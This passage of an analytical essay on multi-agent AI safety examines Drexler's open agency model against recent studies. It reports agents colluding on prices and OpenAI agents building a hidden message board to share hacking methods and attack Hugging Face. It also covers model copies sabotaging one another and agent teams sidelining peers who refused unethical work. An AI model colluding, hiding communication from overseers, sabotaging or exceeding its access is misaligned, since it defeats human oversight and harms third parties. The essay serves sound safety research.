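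Like AI judges with correlated errors, critics that tend to act alike offer much less protection than the same number of independent critics. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Critics built on one such model would share much of their training. The open agency model allows this because it specifies the roles but not which systems fill them.

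Similar agents colluded easily in experiments. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The sellers were few and similar, and they could see one another's prices every round, so the result fits Drexler's account. It also suggests that cutting communication is not enough to prevent collusion while the other conditions remain.

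*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a more serious case, which happened outside a simulated market. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on a cybersecurity evaluation set up a hidden message board, using filenames in a package manager they had broken into. They shared methods of attack and hacked another company, Hugging Face. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the incident is weak evidence of how often agents would collude in ordinary use. It does show that agents assigned to work independently may still find ways to coordinate.

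Opposed components can also fight until one wins, after which the composite is coherent again and pursues the winner's goal. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

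Anthropic ran 120 such conflicts for each model. Some ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up, which left a single agent's goal governing the program. Most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98 per cent of those between copies of the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. Most conflicts between the newer models ended within two hours, so opposed goals did not keep the system divided for long.

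These agents had no aggregation rule to follow, and each had enough access to lock out the others. Stricter limits on access would have prevented much of the sabotage. But a component can also come to dominate without breaking any rule, like the dictator in Arrow's theorem or the more patient of two planners whose weights shift over time. And if components can make binding contracts, they may settle on a shared goal peacefully.

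### Harm without a long-term goal

A system can do great damage without a persistent goal, which counts against the second premise, that the gravest dangers come from such goals. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, though the market as a whole had no goal of crashing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the crash as an example of a feedback loop, in which each trading program's actions change the conditions the others respond to. More recent studies found that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances but did not start it.

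Anthropic produced a small-scale version of such a failure by asking agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. Each agent tried to get its own jobs through, and together they flooded the system with automated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Failures like these may be easier to stop than those of a system with a plan. In 2010 trading could be halted temporarily, and the market had no overall goal that would have led it to work around the halt. This advantage of incoherence depends on someone acting in time, and Hammond and colleagues note that automated systems can act much faster than the people overseeing them. A halt also comes too late if the damage is already irreversible, as it could be when a feedback loop leads to a military conflict.

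Anderson also suggests that many copies of a model could turn harmful together even if none has a goal that persists from one situation to the next. Something in a shared environment, such as a company's code, might trigger the same bad behaviour in all of them. A safety case that relied on the models having no stable goal would not cover this danger. But Anderson considers such correlated failures less risky than deliberate, coordinated scheming, so his argument is compatible with a weaker version of the premise, in which persistent goals are the worst danger but not the only grave one.

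### Teams of well-behaved agents

Two studies compared teams of AI agents with single agents that used the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks in which business aims conflict with ethical ones. In ten of them, agents playing managers, specialists and interns at a consultancy exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. The researchers based these scenarios on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies.

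In the other two tasks, a software team built a program. One program recommended news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using a rubric based on the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the programs, the researchers measured views, misinformation, costs and missed sepsis cases directly. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude Opus:

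| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents in every setting. Single agents refused more of the consultancy requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals only narrowed the ethics gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in two settings but persisted in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without a team.

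The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. When some agents in the consultancy refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. If every agent had held a veto, one refusal would have blocked the proposal. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved another agent's strategy for maximising misinformation.

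In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for causes and remedies using five Claude models. In their software teams, a manager divided the work among eight coding agents. The sepsis task was to write a program that would catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which aim to favour.

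Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two remaining models. In the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone therefore gives little idea of how a team of its copies will behave.

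Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent keeps to its own part and leaves wider problems to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it endangered patients and try to fix it. Averaged across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

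This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the cause. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the AI model that searched the transcripts for them had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its findings with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Group chats and peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought sepsis results back to the level of a single agent and did nearly as well in the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained.

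The two changes seem to work differently. A safety lead made testing and fixing more common, but the document barely affected either and probably made each coder more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that a team can behave like an aligned individual if it knows the safety goals and has the authority to pursue them.

Both studies measure results rather than coherence, and a team that makes the same harmful trade-off every time could be perfectly coherent. To test coherence, researchers could vary the cost of treatment and check whether the team's choices fit a fixed exchange rate between money and missed cases. They could also divide the same work among the coders in different ways and see whether the trade-off changed.

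The agents in these teams also shared a task, so the studies are evidence about divided work, not opposed goals. But they do show that whether division makes a system safer depends partly on what its components would do if they were united. Drexler assumes components that nobody can fully trust, and divides the system so that it cannot pursue a bad goal. Shen, Srinivasan and their colleagues started with components that behaved fairly well alone, and found that dividing the work often kept the system from pursuing a good one.

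### Collectives with goals of their own

Hammond and colleagues describe the opposite worry, that components with simple goals could form a collective that pursues a dangerous goal. We can predict a termite colony's behaviour well by assuming that it wants to build a mound, even though no single termite acts as if it has that goal. In the same way, a group of moderation bots might steadily shift the political views of a social network's users, although each bot only tries to increase engagement or remove unwanted content. Combining components can also create dangerous abilities. Separate systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design a dangerous compound.

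There is little evidence for such collective goals. Hammond and colleagues mention simple robots that build large structures without central control, but knew of no example among advanced AI agents. The OpenAI incident came later and is not clearly an example. Its agents gained abilities by sharing methods of attack, but individual agents already had the group's goal of obtaining the answers to the evaluation.

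Anderson expects groups that escape control to become more ambitious over time. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely than one with a modest goal to get stuck alone and recruit others. Attempts to remove such groups would also leave behind the most persistent and best hidden ones. OpenAI's agents partly fit this account. They mainly sought one another out after getting stuck, but their goal did not become more ambitious.

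A unified collective is more likely when the agents are copies of one model, which tend to act alike, and when they share records, which let them coordinate over time. Training can also make it more likely. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, which assigns them tasks, made them more willing to defer to other agents. Using different models, keeping separate records and limiting the channels of communication make a unified collective less likely.

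Training agents to compete is a riskier way to stop them from acting together. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and it disappeared in a later model trained without either.

Some features that hinder collusion may also weaken safety. Drexler recommends giving each component only the information its task requires, partly because components that know little about the wider situation find it harder to conspire. The coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams worked similarly, on separate modules without direct contact, and they often failed to notice that the finished program would harm patients. Drexler's design includes separate overseers who report to people, which those teams lacked,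 so the study does not test his proposal, but it suggests that at least one overseer must see the whole system and have the power to change it. A safety lead with that power can restore a good goal that the team has lost, but a lead with a bad goal is also the component best placed to impose it on the others.
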